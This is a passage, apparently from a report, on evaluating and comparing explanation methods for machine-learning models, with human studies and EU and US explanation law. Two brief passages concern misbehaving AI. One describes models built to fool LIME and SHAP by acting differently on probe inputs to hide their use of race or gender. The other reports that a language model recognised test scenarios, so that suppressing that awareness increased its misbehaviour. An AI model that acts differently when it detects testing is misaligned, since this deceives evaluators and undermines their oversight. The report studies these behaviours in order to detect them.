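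Another test, infidelity, checks the numbers in an explanation as well as their order. It alters the input many times and calculates

infidelity = the average of (predicted change − actual change)²

where the explanation supplies the predicted change. Suppose we delete one of our applicant's features at a time and predict the fall in the score from the feature's attribution. Gradient × input gives 3, 3, 1 and 4, which are exactly the falls that occur, so its infidelity is 0. Marginal SHAP has an infidelity of 1.125. But if we delete random sets of features, including each feature half the time, SHAP still has an infidelity of 1.125 and gradient × input has 2.25. Gradient × input predicts a fall of 6 when loan size and guarantor both disappear, although the score falls by only 3. Which explainer wins depends on which features we delete together.

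Deletion also creates unrealistic inputs, as LIME and SHAP do. A photograph with grey holes, for example, may change a network's output for reasons unrelated to the missing content. Deletion can also hide the importance of redundant features. If a spam filter blocks any message that contains "prize" or "winner", deleting one of these words from a message with both changes nothing, so the word wrongly appears unimportant.

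Rawal and colleagues add that someone could define the deletions so that LIME or SHAP gets a perfect score. A milder version of this problem affects *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which tested four explainers on networks trained on relational databases. Explainers that ranked the columns similarly generally had similar fidelity scores. On one citation task, Mask Learning differed from the other three in both its ranking and its score. But the fidelity test deleted columns in the same way as those three, while Mask Learning shuffles the values in a column. Its different score may therefore partly reflect the choice of test.

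### Retraining without the features

Remove and Retrain (ROAR), a test by Hooker and colleagues, removes the features that an explainer ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered inputs and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the altered inputs are not unfamiliar to the new model, a loss of accuracy should mean that the removed features held useful information.

However, the test no longer measures the model that was explained. If the lender sets every applicant's savings to 0 and keeps the formula, the expected squared error is 8. If the lender retrains without savings, home ownership partly replaces them, and the error is only 4. The first figure measures how much the original formula relies on savings, and the second measures how much information only savings provide. An explainer that correctly reports heavy use of a replaceable feature will do badly on ROAR.

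Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Unifying VXAI* that retraining can change a model in uncontrolled ways. As Krishna and colleagues point out, people often use post-hoc explainers because they have no access to the model, in which case they can't retrain it.

### Stability

An explainer may be unstable because it gives different answers when we run it twice on the same case, or because its answer changes sharply when the case changes slightly. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) tests for the first kind of instability. It runs LIME, SHAP, a counterfactual method called DiCE and a random explainer 50 times on each case, using 50 cases from each of four datasets. It then checks whether the differences between features' scores are large compared with the variation between runs. If loan size scores 1.5 and home ownership scores 1, but each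 score varies by a point from run to run, we can't rely on their order.

For the second kind of instability, a common measure is

the largest value of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, for inputs x′ close to x

where φ is the list of attributions. If our applicant's loan size rises from 1 to 1.1, marginal SHAP gives both loan size and guarantor 0.15 more points, so the ratio is about 2.1.

A useless explainer that gave every applicant the same four numbers would score 0, the best possible result. The measure also penalises explainers for reflecting real changes in the model's behaviour. Near a split in a decision tree, a tiny change to the input can lead to a different prediction for a different reason, so a faithful explanation must change too. Stability is therefore worth comparing only between explainers that are about equally faithful.

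### Comparing with a known answer

If we can read the model, we can check an explanation against it. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments in which Guidotti did this. Rule-based explainers missed some features in the true rules as the number of features grew, and feature-importance explainers left out relevant features or gave them the wrong weights. Guidotti concluded that it may be a mistake to judge such explanations mainly by how closely they match the model's predictions.

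The right answer is less clear when the explanation is a list of numbers. Studies often use the coefficients of a linear model. But suppose the coefficient on savings is 2 and an applicant has savings of 0, which is the average. Marginal SHAP correctly reports that savings contribute 0 points to the difference from the average score. Using coefficients as the right answer automatically gives the gradient full marks and penalises SHAP for measuring something different.

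Another weakness of this approach, found by Rawal and colleagues, is that the six agreement measures compare explanations with the coefficients only by order and sign. An explanation therefore gets the same score whether the model's coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.5 and 0.3, although the first model relies relatively more on its first feature. The coefficients are also the same for every case, so the test favours explainers that give every case the same explanation.

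For photographs, the "known answer" is often an area a person has marked. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that scoring explanations against that area penalises faithful explanations of models that rely on the background. It can also reward an explainer that always highlights the centre of the image, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

### Attempts to bring order to the tests

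Dembinsky and colleagues carried out the largest review of automatic tests for explanations. They assessed 1,459 papers and included 362 that proposed a test or a variant of one. They sorted these tests into 41 groups and labelled each by what it measures. Fidelity is the most common goal, with 18 groups. The largest group, which draws on 119 papers, compares explanations with datasets that have a known answer. Eight groups contain only one paper each.

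The review also sorts tests by how much they interfere with the model or its inputs. Some use only the explanation, while others observe the model's outputs, alter the input, alter the model, or need a specially designed dataset or model. Someone checking an explanation of a deployed model can usually rule out the last two kinds. But the researchers did not run the tests, so the review doesn't show which ones agree. They also found few thresholds for what counts as a good score, and suggest using several tests and comparing the results with those of a random explainer.

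Shanklin and colleagues take a more theoretical approach, describing a test of faithfulness as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a success in each comparison, and how to combine the results. In our infidelity example, changing only the first choice changed the winner. They argue that the term "faithfulness" leaves these choices open, so researchers should expect several legitimate tests and justify their choice by what the explanation is for. This argument is more convincing than the search for one correct test. For example, if an applicant wants to know what losing the guarantor would do, we should delete one feature at a time.

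Most evidence suggests that different tests do not rank explainers consistently. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability checks from psychology to tests of saliency maps and found that the tests did not measure the same thing. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) also cites that work and concludes that faithfulness should not be the only criterion. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), which covers 16 tabular datasets, the ranking of explainers reversed when the measure changed from fidelity to relevance. The paper's own method optimises relevance, which gave it an advantage on that measure.

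Combining the scores does not solve this. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* averages deletion, insertion and a third score of the same type with equal weight. Such an average would have hidden Grad-CAM's opposite results for insertion and deletion on ResNet-50.

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard form for recording how researchers measured an explanation's quality and when that measurement is valid. The form doesn't require any particular test, so researchers could still choose the most flattering one, but their choice would be easier to notice.

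### AXE and hidden use of a protected attribute

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE to avoid both artificial inputs and supposed right answers. It tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict what the model does:

1. For each case, it takes the n most important features in the explanation.
2. It finds the k cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone.
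3. It predicts the model's decision from its decisions on those k cases.
4. The score is the share of cases in which this prediction is right.

The researchers tried AXE on models built to deceive explainers. Each model uses a protected attribute, either race or gender, to make decisions about real people. It behaves differently on the unusual inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, so the explainer names a harmless feature instead.

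For each of ten such models, covering lending and criminal justice, the researchers compared correct explanations, which named the protected attribute, with misleading ones, which named a harmless feature. AXE scored the correct explanations higher in all ten cases, giving them at least 0.955 and the misleading ones at most 0.765. On the same comparison, a test that alters the most important features and measures the change in output failed in three cases, and one that alters the unimportant features failed in seven.

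This is strong evidence that AXE can detect this particular attack. However, a single feature decides the outcome in each of these models, which makes the task easy for AXE. Real models use many features, and some of them are correlated.

The lender's second model of loan profits, 3·x1·x2 + 2.5·x4, doesn't use home ownership. If the lender approves every score above 0 and we have a very large number of past applicants, an explanation that names only savings would get an AXE score of about 79%, and one that names only home ownership would get 74%. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the model's decisions, and a proxy can predict them almost as well as the feature it stands in for. An auditor should therefore not treat a high AXE score as proof that the model uses the features in the explanation.

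### Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation may still be useless to the person receiving it, so researchers also run experiments on people. According to Krishna and colleagues, a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that first appeared in 2018 found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. So an explanation that helps people predict a model, as anchors did in the study of 26 students, may not help them catch its errors.

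*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 study by Narayanan and colleagues with 100 participants. People responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were longer, repeated variables or contained more separate ideas. In the 20 studies of explainability that *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviews, showing several types of explanation at once could increase mental effort. Heat maps sometimes increased trust, though more trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

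The best summary of the evidence on decisions is a meta-analysis of 27 articles by Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It covers classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed options, and makes two comparisons:

| People with AI predictions and explanations, compared with | Participants | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| People with no AI support | 4,589 | Better performance |
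| People with AI predictions only | 7,706 | Small additional gain |

Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanations, because in the first the predictions alone may account for the improvement. Even the small gain may be an overestimate, since Haag found that studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger effects.

Haag also compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples from the data, and found no significant difference in their effect on performance. A designer therefore can't justify choosing counterfactuals over attributions by pointing to the average result. This doesn't prove that the three are equally useful, because the studies used different tasks and participants.

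In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 people recruited online to classify extracts from radiology reports as normal or abnormal. Participants saw no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. Explanations improved performance, especially when the AI was confident or the participant was unsure. They also made people more likely to correct a wrong first impression, even when the AI's recommendation was wrong. The participants were not radiologists, and the researchers did not compare different explainers.

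The small average gain could mean that the explanations contain little useful information, or that people don't use it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) separates these possibilities by estimating how much an ideal user could gain. It reanalyses two experiments, one on detecting deceptive text and one on judging whether a text is positive or negative. Making full use of the information in the text could have raised accuracy by roughly 10% and 15%, respectively, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. This approach can also identify experiments in which no explanation could improve decisions because the prediction already contains all the useful information.

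People may need feedback to learn how to use explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that told participants how well they were doing, some with explanations and some without. Without feedback, participants have no way to discover that convincing explanations often accompany wrong answers.

Most of this research concerns explanations of single predictions, but *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested an explanation of an AI's overall logic. In two experiments with financial incentives, experts could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to the AI. Those who first received the explanation became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. Explaining each prediction would help less with this decision, because experts have to choose whether to delegate before they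 see the AI's answer.

### Which comparisons are fair

Two explainers can be compared only if they are used to answer the same question. For our applicant, marginal SHAP attributes 1.5 points to loan size, while the partial dependence curve for loan size is flat. Replacing this applicant's loan size with the average lowers the score by 3, so SHAP is closer on that test. But if we add one unit to everyone's loan, the average score doesn't change, so partial dependence is exactly right. A ranking based on the average of the two test results would help neither the applicant nor someone studying the whole model.

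Dembinsky and colleagues note that most tests can be adapted to both local and global explanations. Both kinds can then be scored, but the scores still measure success at different tasks. It is fair to compare SHAP with LIME on one applicant, or partial dependence with accumulated local effects on the whole model. Comparing a local explanation with a global one is fair only if both serve the same purpose, such as helping a loan officer predict the next decision, and the test measures how well they serve it.

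Chaduvula and colleagues give an example from AI agents, which complete tasks in many steps. Feature attributions could show which types of behaviour went with success across many runs, but they could not reliably show which rule the agent had broken in a particular failed run. Checking that run's log step by step could reliably identify the broken rule. The attributions may have been accurate, but they described a pattern across runs, and a developer repairing one failure needs to know where it occurred.

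Even explainers that answer the same question need to be compared on the same model, the same cases and the same units. If one explainer uses superpixels and another uses text boxes, the difference in their scores may come entirely from the units, as LIME's results on scanned documents showed. The explainers should also fill in missing features in the same way, unless we are testing that choice, and use similar amounts of computation if speed matters to the user.

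Dembinsky and colleagues found no automatic test for portability, and regard it as a property of the method that we can describe but not measure on individual explanations. We can compare explainers by listing the models each one runs on, but we have to test an explainer's faithfulness separately on each model.

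## Comparing explanations across systems in use

Suppose a second lender scores our applicant, and both lenders publish SHAP values. The first attributes 4 points to savings and the second attributes 200. We can't conclude that savings matter more to the second lender, or even that the lenders use different formulas.

### Why attribution scores from two systems don't line up

The simplest obstacle is the output scale. If the second lender multiplies the original formula by 50, every attribution grows by the same factor, and dividing each one by the total removes the difference. A curved scale is harder to deal with. Suppose the second lender instead converts the score f into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Here are the SHAP values for our applicant, compared with a reference case of all zeros:

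| Output | Loan size | Guarantor | Home ownership | Savings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Probability, in percentage points (rounded) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 50 |

Home ownership moves from last place to second, although the two lenders would rank any group of applicants in the same order. Loan size and guarantor add their 3 points only once SHAP has revealed both to the model. By then the other features have often raised the probability close to 1, where extra points hardly change it.

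The explanation also depends on the baseline, because marginal SHAP compares an applicant with the lender's own past applicants. If the second lender's applicants are wealthier, with average savings of 2, our applicant's savings contribute 4 points at the first lender and 0 at the second, even if both use the same formula on the same scale.

The two lenders may not record the same features either. If the second one doesn't ask about home ownership, its model may attribute some of the effect of home ownership to savings. Systems of different kinds may have no features in common, and there is no shared scale for comparing the intensity of a heatmap on an X-ray with the weight of a missed loan payment.

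Finally, the explainers may not have had the same access to the models. If one lender publishes exact Shapley values and an outsider estimates the other lender's by sampling, a difference between the two sets of values may come from the explainers.

### What can be compared

We can directly compare the behaviour of two systems that do the same job. For example, an auditor could send the same thousand loan applications to two lenders' systems, resend them with the guarantor removed, and count how many approvals turn into refusals at each lender. The counts are comparable because an approval or refusal means the same thing at both lenders. The auditor needs only query access, but the two systems must accept the same inputs.

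We can also compare systems by how much their explanations help people with a task, such as predicting the system's next decision. For language models, Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that explanations achieved. This share has no units, so it could apply to any system. But a higher share doesn't necessarily mean better explanations, because a loan decision may be much easier to predict than a diagnosis.

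The most useful way to compare systems that do different jobs is to describe whether anyone can read the model, what access the explainer has, what one explanation covers and in what units, who receives it, and what evidence supports it.

The recipient of an explanation affects which of the other answers matter most. In *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, Krutský, Němeček and colleagues match recipients to six desirable properties and treat faithfulness as essential for everyone. A school checking cheating-detection software against its own experience also needs robust explanations that experts can verify. A student whom the software accuses needs an explanation that is easy to understand and suggests how to change the outcome. They leave out whether an explanation is local or global, treating that as a separate question. This is a serious gap, because the student needs an explanation of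 one decision, while an auditor usually needs to know about the whole system.

### Explainability Fact Sheets

Sokol and Flach (2019) proposed in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that every explainer come with a standard description. Their template has 36 items in five groups. The right-hand column below gives some possible entries for the first lender's use of marginal SHAP.

| Group | What the items cover | The lender's SHAP values |
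|---|---|---|
| Functional (9 items) | Type of task, scope, models it works on, computation, assumptions | One prediction; any model; 16 combinations of features; ignores correlations |
| Operational (10) | Form of the explanation, audience, causal or not, source of the information | Four numbers for people who know what SHAP is; describes the formula, not the world |
| Usability (11) | Soundness, completeness, brevity, whether people can act on it | Adds up to the score of 8; doesn't show how far it applies to other applicants |
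| Safety (4) | Leaks, misuse, consistency, quality | Reveals the weights to anyone who knows the form of the formula |
| Validation (2) | User studies and synthetic experiments | No user study |

The template covers all three dimensions of this report. Scope can be local, cohort (a group of cases) or global. Portability has three levels: any model, one family of models, or a single type such as decision trees. A third item records whether the explanation comes from the model itself, from a separate explainer, or from a simpler model that mimics the whole black box. Another item records whether the recipient has to understand the model or its features.

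The safety group covers risks that most comparisons of explainers ignore. A counterfactual for a decision tree can reveal the exact threshold at a split, and an explanation of a nearest-neighbour model can reveal someone's record from the training data. Sokol and Flach suggest vaguer wording, such as "slightly more", as one protection, but this is less useful to an applicant who wants to know how much more to save. They also ask how many explanations an outsider would need to copy the model or learn to game it.

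One of their safety requirements is questionable. They say explanations of the same case should ideally be comparable across different models trained on the same data, because explanations should reflect the underlying phenomenon. But equally accurate models can use different features, as the three models of loan profits showed. A faithful explainer has to report these differences, so it would do badly on this requirement.

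A more practical limitation is that a fact sheet describes a method rather than a particular deployed system. Most of Sokol and Flach's example for LIME would be the same whether a bank or a hospital used LIME. They recommend stating whether an entry describes the algorithm or a particular implementation, since software can lose properties that the theory guarantees. Someone comparing two deployed systems would need a sheet for each that gives its settings, baseline and model version.

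### Standards and disclosure schemes

IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closer to grading a system in use. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users, level 3 includes a function that explains what the system has just done, and level 4 includes one that answers "what would you do if…?" Two different systems can therefore have the same level, but the level indicates what kind of explanation is available, not whether it is faithful. A newer international standard, ISO/IEC 12792:2025, provides a taxonomy for describing the transparency of AI systems.

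In the EU, standards will also have legal weight. Under the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, a high-risk system that follows the relevant harmonised standards is presumed to meet the Act's requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026, they published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Companies therefore have no harmonised standard that defines a sufficient explanation.

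Developers of language models disclose information mainly through system cards, which are reports describing their tests of a new model. Each developer chooses most of the contents, so two cards may cover different tests or define the same test differently. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models to help show compliance, but following it doesn't give them the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

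### A scorecard, a dental classifier and a language model

The following table applies the five descriptive questions to three real systems. The FICO score is the best-known credit score in the United States. AssistDent is software that marks possible early tooth decay on X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a language model that Anthropic released in September 2025. Newer models have replaced it, but its system card is a useful example of an explanation that uses the model's internals.

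| | FICO score | AssistDent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the model? | A points table is readable, but FICO keeps its formulas secret | No | No |
| What access does the explainer have? | Full access for FICO; none for the consumer | The marks are the software's own output | Activations for Anthropic; only text for users |
| What does one explanation cover? | Five categories for the whole score; a few reasons for one person | One X-ray | One answer for users; patterns of behaviour in the system card |
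| In what units? | Credit factors | Areas of the image | Words for users; internal features in the card |
| Who receives it? | Consumers and lenders | The dentist | Users; readers of the card |
| What evidence supports it? | The reasons can come directly from the points | A randomised trial of the software as a whole | Experiments that changed internal features |

A traditional scorecard gives points for each answer and adds them up, so anyone who has the table of points can see how the model works. The public gets much less detail. FICO says that payment history makes up 35% of its score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and credit mix 10% each. These weights are typical for the population, but FICO warns that a category's importance varies from person to person, so someone with a short credit history can't use the 15% to work out how many points they lost because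 of it.

The personal reasons that come with a score are more specific. They need no separate explainer, because the points show which factors lost a person the most points. Sokol and Flach say that soundness, their term for faithfulness, doesn't apply to an explanation that comes from the model itself. But someone still has to choose which few factors to name and what to compare them with, and a consumer can't check either choice.

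*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry* (Thaweesapphithak, Thongchotchat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 19 studies, describes a randomised trial of AssistDent with 23 dentists and 24 X-rays. Dentists with the software found 75.8% of the early decay, compared with 44.3% for those without it. But their specificity was lower, at 85.4% compared with 96.3%, so their false alarm rate was about 15% rather than 4%.

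The review counts AssistDent's marks as "proxy" explainability because they help a dentist to interpret the output. This seems too generous. A mark is the software's prediction of where there is decay, and it doesn't show what in the image led to that prediction. The trial is good evidence that the software changes what dentists find, but it provides no evidence about whether an explanation helps.

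Most of the other studies used standard explainers, usually Grad-CAM for images and SHAP for tabular data, without testing the explanations with dentists. One study applied LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to a vision transformer that classified X-rays with 96.6% accuracy, but the review rated its overall risk of bias as high. Thaweesapphithak and colleagues state that 14 of the 19 studies had a high risk, although their table of ratings shows 12. Small datasets and a lack of testing on data from elsewhere were common problems. A heat map may accurately show what a model relied on even if the model performs poorly at another clinic.

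Only one of the 19 studies measured the effect of explanations on people's understanding. That study explained a forensic model that predicts a person's sex from dental X-rays, and reported better understanding and trust. The 24 participants were dental and data-science students, so the result may not apply to practising dentists.

The explanation available for the language model depends on who is asking. A user can ask Claude why it gave an answer and will get a fluent reply, but Mayne and colleagues found that such self-explanations from other models provide only part of the information needed to predict those models' behaviour. Anthropic's researchers could examine the activations and, according to the system card, identified internal representations linked to recognising that a scenario was fake or a test. When they suppressed some of these representations, the model misbehaved more often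 in some tests.

This is stronger evidence than a fluent reply, because the researchers changed the model and observed the result. Access also matters in a comparison, because an outside auditor can't repeat the experiment without the model's activations. A user can't apply the finding to their own question either, since the card describes a pattern over many test cases.

The scorecard has the most direct link between model and explanation, the dental software has the only randomised trial, and the language model has the most detailed study of its internals. I wouldn't combine these into one ranking, because a hospital choosing software should care most about trials with clinicians, while a regulator investigating a refused loan should care most about whether the stated reasons match the calculation.

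### How practitioners choose and check explainers

Few people who use explainers seem to make comparisons this carefully. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, ICML 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explainers. Feature attribution was the most common type, used by 24 of them (70.6%), but those 24 reported 16 different techniques. Two teams that both report "feature attribution" are therefore unlikely to have comparable results.

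Respondents could give more than one reason for their choice of method. Ease of implementation or good documentation influenced 52.9% of them, popularity 47.1%, and rigorous research and testing only 29.4%. To check that the explanations were correct, 44.1% said they had compared them with expert knowledge and 35.3% said they had used a quantitative measure. Eight respondents (23.5%) had not tested correctness, and five of them assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

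About three quarters of respondents still said that the explainer had helped moderately or significantly. This is consistent with the other answers, since an explanation can prompt someone to find an error in the data without being faithful. But 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so some of them may have been wrong about how much the explainer helped. Only 8.8% named compliance with regulations as a goal.

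The sample is small and probably not typical. Of the 34 respondents, 24 (70.6%) worked in academia and six (17.6%) in industry. People who found explainers useful may also have been more willing to answer. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate what share of companies test their explanations, but a group made up mainly of academics probably doesn't test less than companies do.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. They found that 77% proposed a new method, 56% reported tests of faithfulness and 11% included a user study. They used a language model to classify the papers, and its answers matched their own on 88% of a sample of 25. That is accurate enough to show that most papers propose methods, but the figure for user studies is less reliable, because an error rate of around 12% could greatly change a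 share of 11%.

The paper ends with a checklist for future research: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a suitable test of faithfulness, a concrete application, and an evaluation with the intended users. A buyer could ask a company that sells an explainer about the same five points.

### What the law requires in late 2026

The rules that matter most for our examples are the EU's AI Act, its data-protection law (the GDPR), and US rules on refusing credit. None of them generally requires a model that people can read or a specific explainer. They differ mainly in what an explanation has to cover and who receives it.

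Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that a regulation amending the AI Act's dates took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed some duties but kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). The European Parliament states that the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

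The Act requires three kinds of explanation for high-risk systems. Under Article 11, the provider (the company that develops the system) must prepare technical documentation of its design and logic. Articles 13 and 14 require instructions that help the deployer, such as a bank, interpret the output and oversee the system. Article 86 gives a person affected by certain decisions the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

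It is less clear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests that it follows the general date of August 2026. But it applies only to systems in Annex III, and most of the rules for those systems start in December 2027. The limit to Annex III also excludes dental software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient would have no right to an explanation under this article. The right covers a general-purpose language model only when someone uses the model for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets a loan.

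Article 15 of the GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that only calculates scores therefore can't always leave the explanation to the lender.

In February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court decided what the information must contain. A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how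 far different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the relevant authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Publishing its formula might therefore not be enough for our lender to meet its duty. The court suggested something close to a counterfactual, but didn't say which counterfactual to give when there are several.

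US law calls for a shorter explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal, which lenders give in an adverse-action notice. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the model is complex. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Conditional SHAP seems unsuitable for finding these reasons, because it can attribute importance to a feature that the model never uses.

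The commentary allows several ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a score. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. These two methods can pick out different factors. Suppose our lender requires a score of at least 3 and refuses a homeowner with no guarantor, a loan size of 0.3 and savings of −0.3, who scores −0.5. We treat loan size and guarantor as one factor.

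| Factor | Applicant's points | Below the average for all applicants by | Below the average for those who just pass by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size and guarantor | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.73 |
| Home ownership | 1 | – | – |
| Savings | −0.6 | 0.6 | 2.17 |

With the first method, the main reason is a fairly large loan without a guarantor, while with the second it is low savings. Both methods are acceptable, so two lenders with the same model and applicant can lawfully name different main reasons. Anyone comparing notices from different lenders would need to know which method each lender uses.

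Under the court's approach in Austria, the lender might instead say that it would have approved the loan with savings of 1.45 or a loan size of −0.87. Unlike the US notice, this shows the applicant how much would have to change. A guarantor alone would not have been enough, since the score would have risen only to 1.3.

| Rule | In use in late 2026? | Must the model be readable? | What the explanation covers | Who receives it |
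|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Not yet for credit scoring or medical devices | No | The whole system | Authorities |
| AI Act, Articles 13–14 | Not yet for credit scoring or medical devices | No, but deployers must be able to interpret the output | The system and its outputs | Deployers |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Start date for Annex III systems unclear | No | One decision | The affected person |
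| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | No | The logic used for one person | The affected person |
| US Regulation B | Yes | No, but the lender must know the real reasons | One refusal, usually in up to four factors | The applicant |

On access, these rules mostly let companies choose the explainer. Krutský and colleagues note that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act requires explainers at all. A bank that buys a closed model still needs enough information from the developer to explain a decision. A model-agnostic explainer could produce an explanation without the developer's help, but the bank would have to show that it reflects what the model did.

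### Matching explainers to the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which explainers suit which of the Act's duties by translating its articles into properties of explanations. In their reading, Article 86 requires an explanation to include all the features that influenced the output and no others, and to be short, stable and somewhat resistant to deliberate manipulation. Article 11 calls for detail instead of brevity.

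They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each property and divided the ratings by 5. Within each of three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), they took a weighted average:

category score = Σ λs · rating(s) / Σ λs

The weight λ is 1 for a mandatory property, 0.75 for a preferable one and 0.5 for a partial one. The overall score is the unweighted average of the category scores. Methods with the wrong scope are excluded before scoring, so partial dependence plots don't qualify for Article 86, and anchors don't qualify for Article 11.

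For Article 86, SHAP scores 1 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, for an overall score of 0.80. The table shows the overall Article 86 score for six of the methods, including three whose scores we can calculate from the published ratings. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build a set of rules, and CEM searches for the smallest set of features whose presence or absence supports a prediction.

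| Method | Stability (1–5) | Brevity (1–5) | Overall for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 1 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

No method fully meets the requirements. Article 86 requires an explanation that is both short and stable, but the three methods rated above 3 for brevity all have the lowest possible rating for stability, so a refused applicant who asked twice could receive two different short explanations. SHAP also comes first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84, and for Article 11, with 0.76. Its weaknesses there are incomplete coverage of the model's reasoning and, for Article 11, too little detail. Surrogate decision trees give the most detail but also have the lowest rating for stability.

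The calculation inflates the scores in two ways. Because ratings start at 1, a method with the worst rating on everything would still score 0.2. Because the score is an average, a method can also make up for failing a mandatory property by doing well on another. Anchors, for example, come second for Article 86 despite their low rating for stability. A court would be unlikely to accept an explanation that changes each time just because it is short.

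The ratings are also open to dispute. ChatGPT produced first estimates, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They gave SHAP full marks for identifying all the features that contribute and no others, which is hard to reconcile with conditional SHAP's tendency to credit features the model does not use. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not test changes to the ratings.

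Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores are not proof of compliance, and suggest using SHAP as the main evidence, with simpler rules or examples for the public. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling is a reason to give counterfactuals a larger role in explaining a refused loan. The lender could fix the random seed and the distance function so that the same request returns the same answer, and report several counterfactuals so that the applicant doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.
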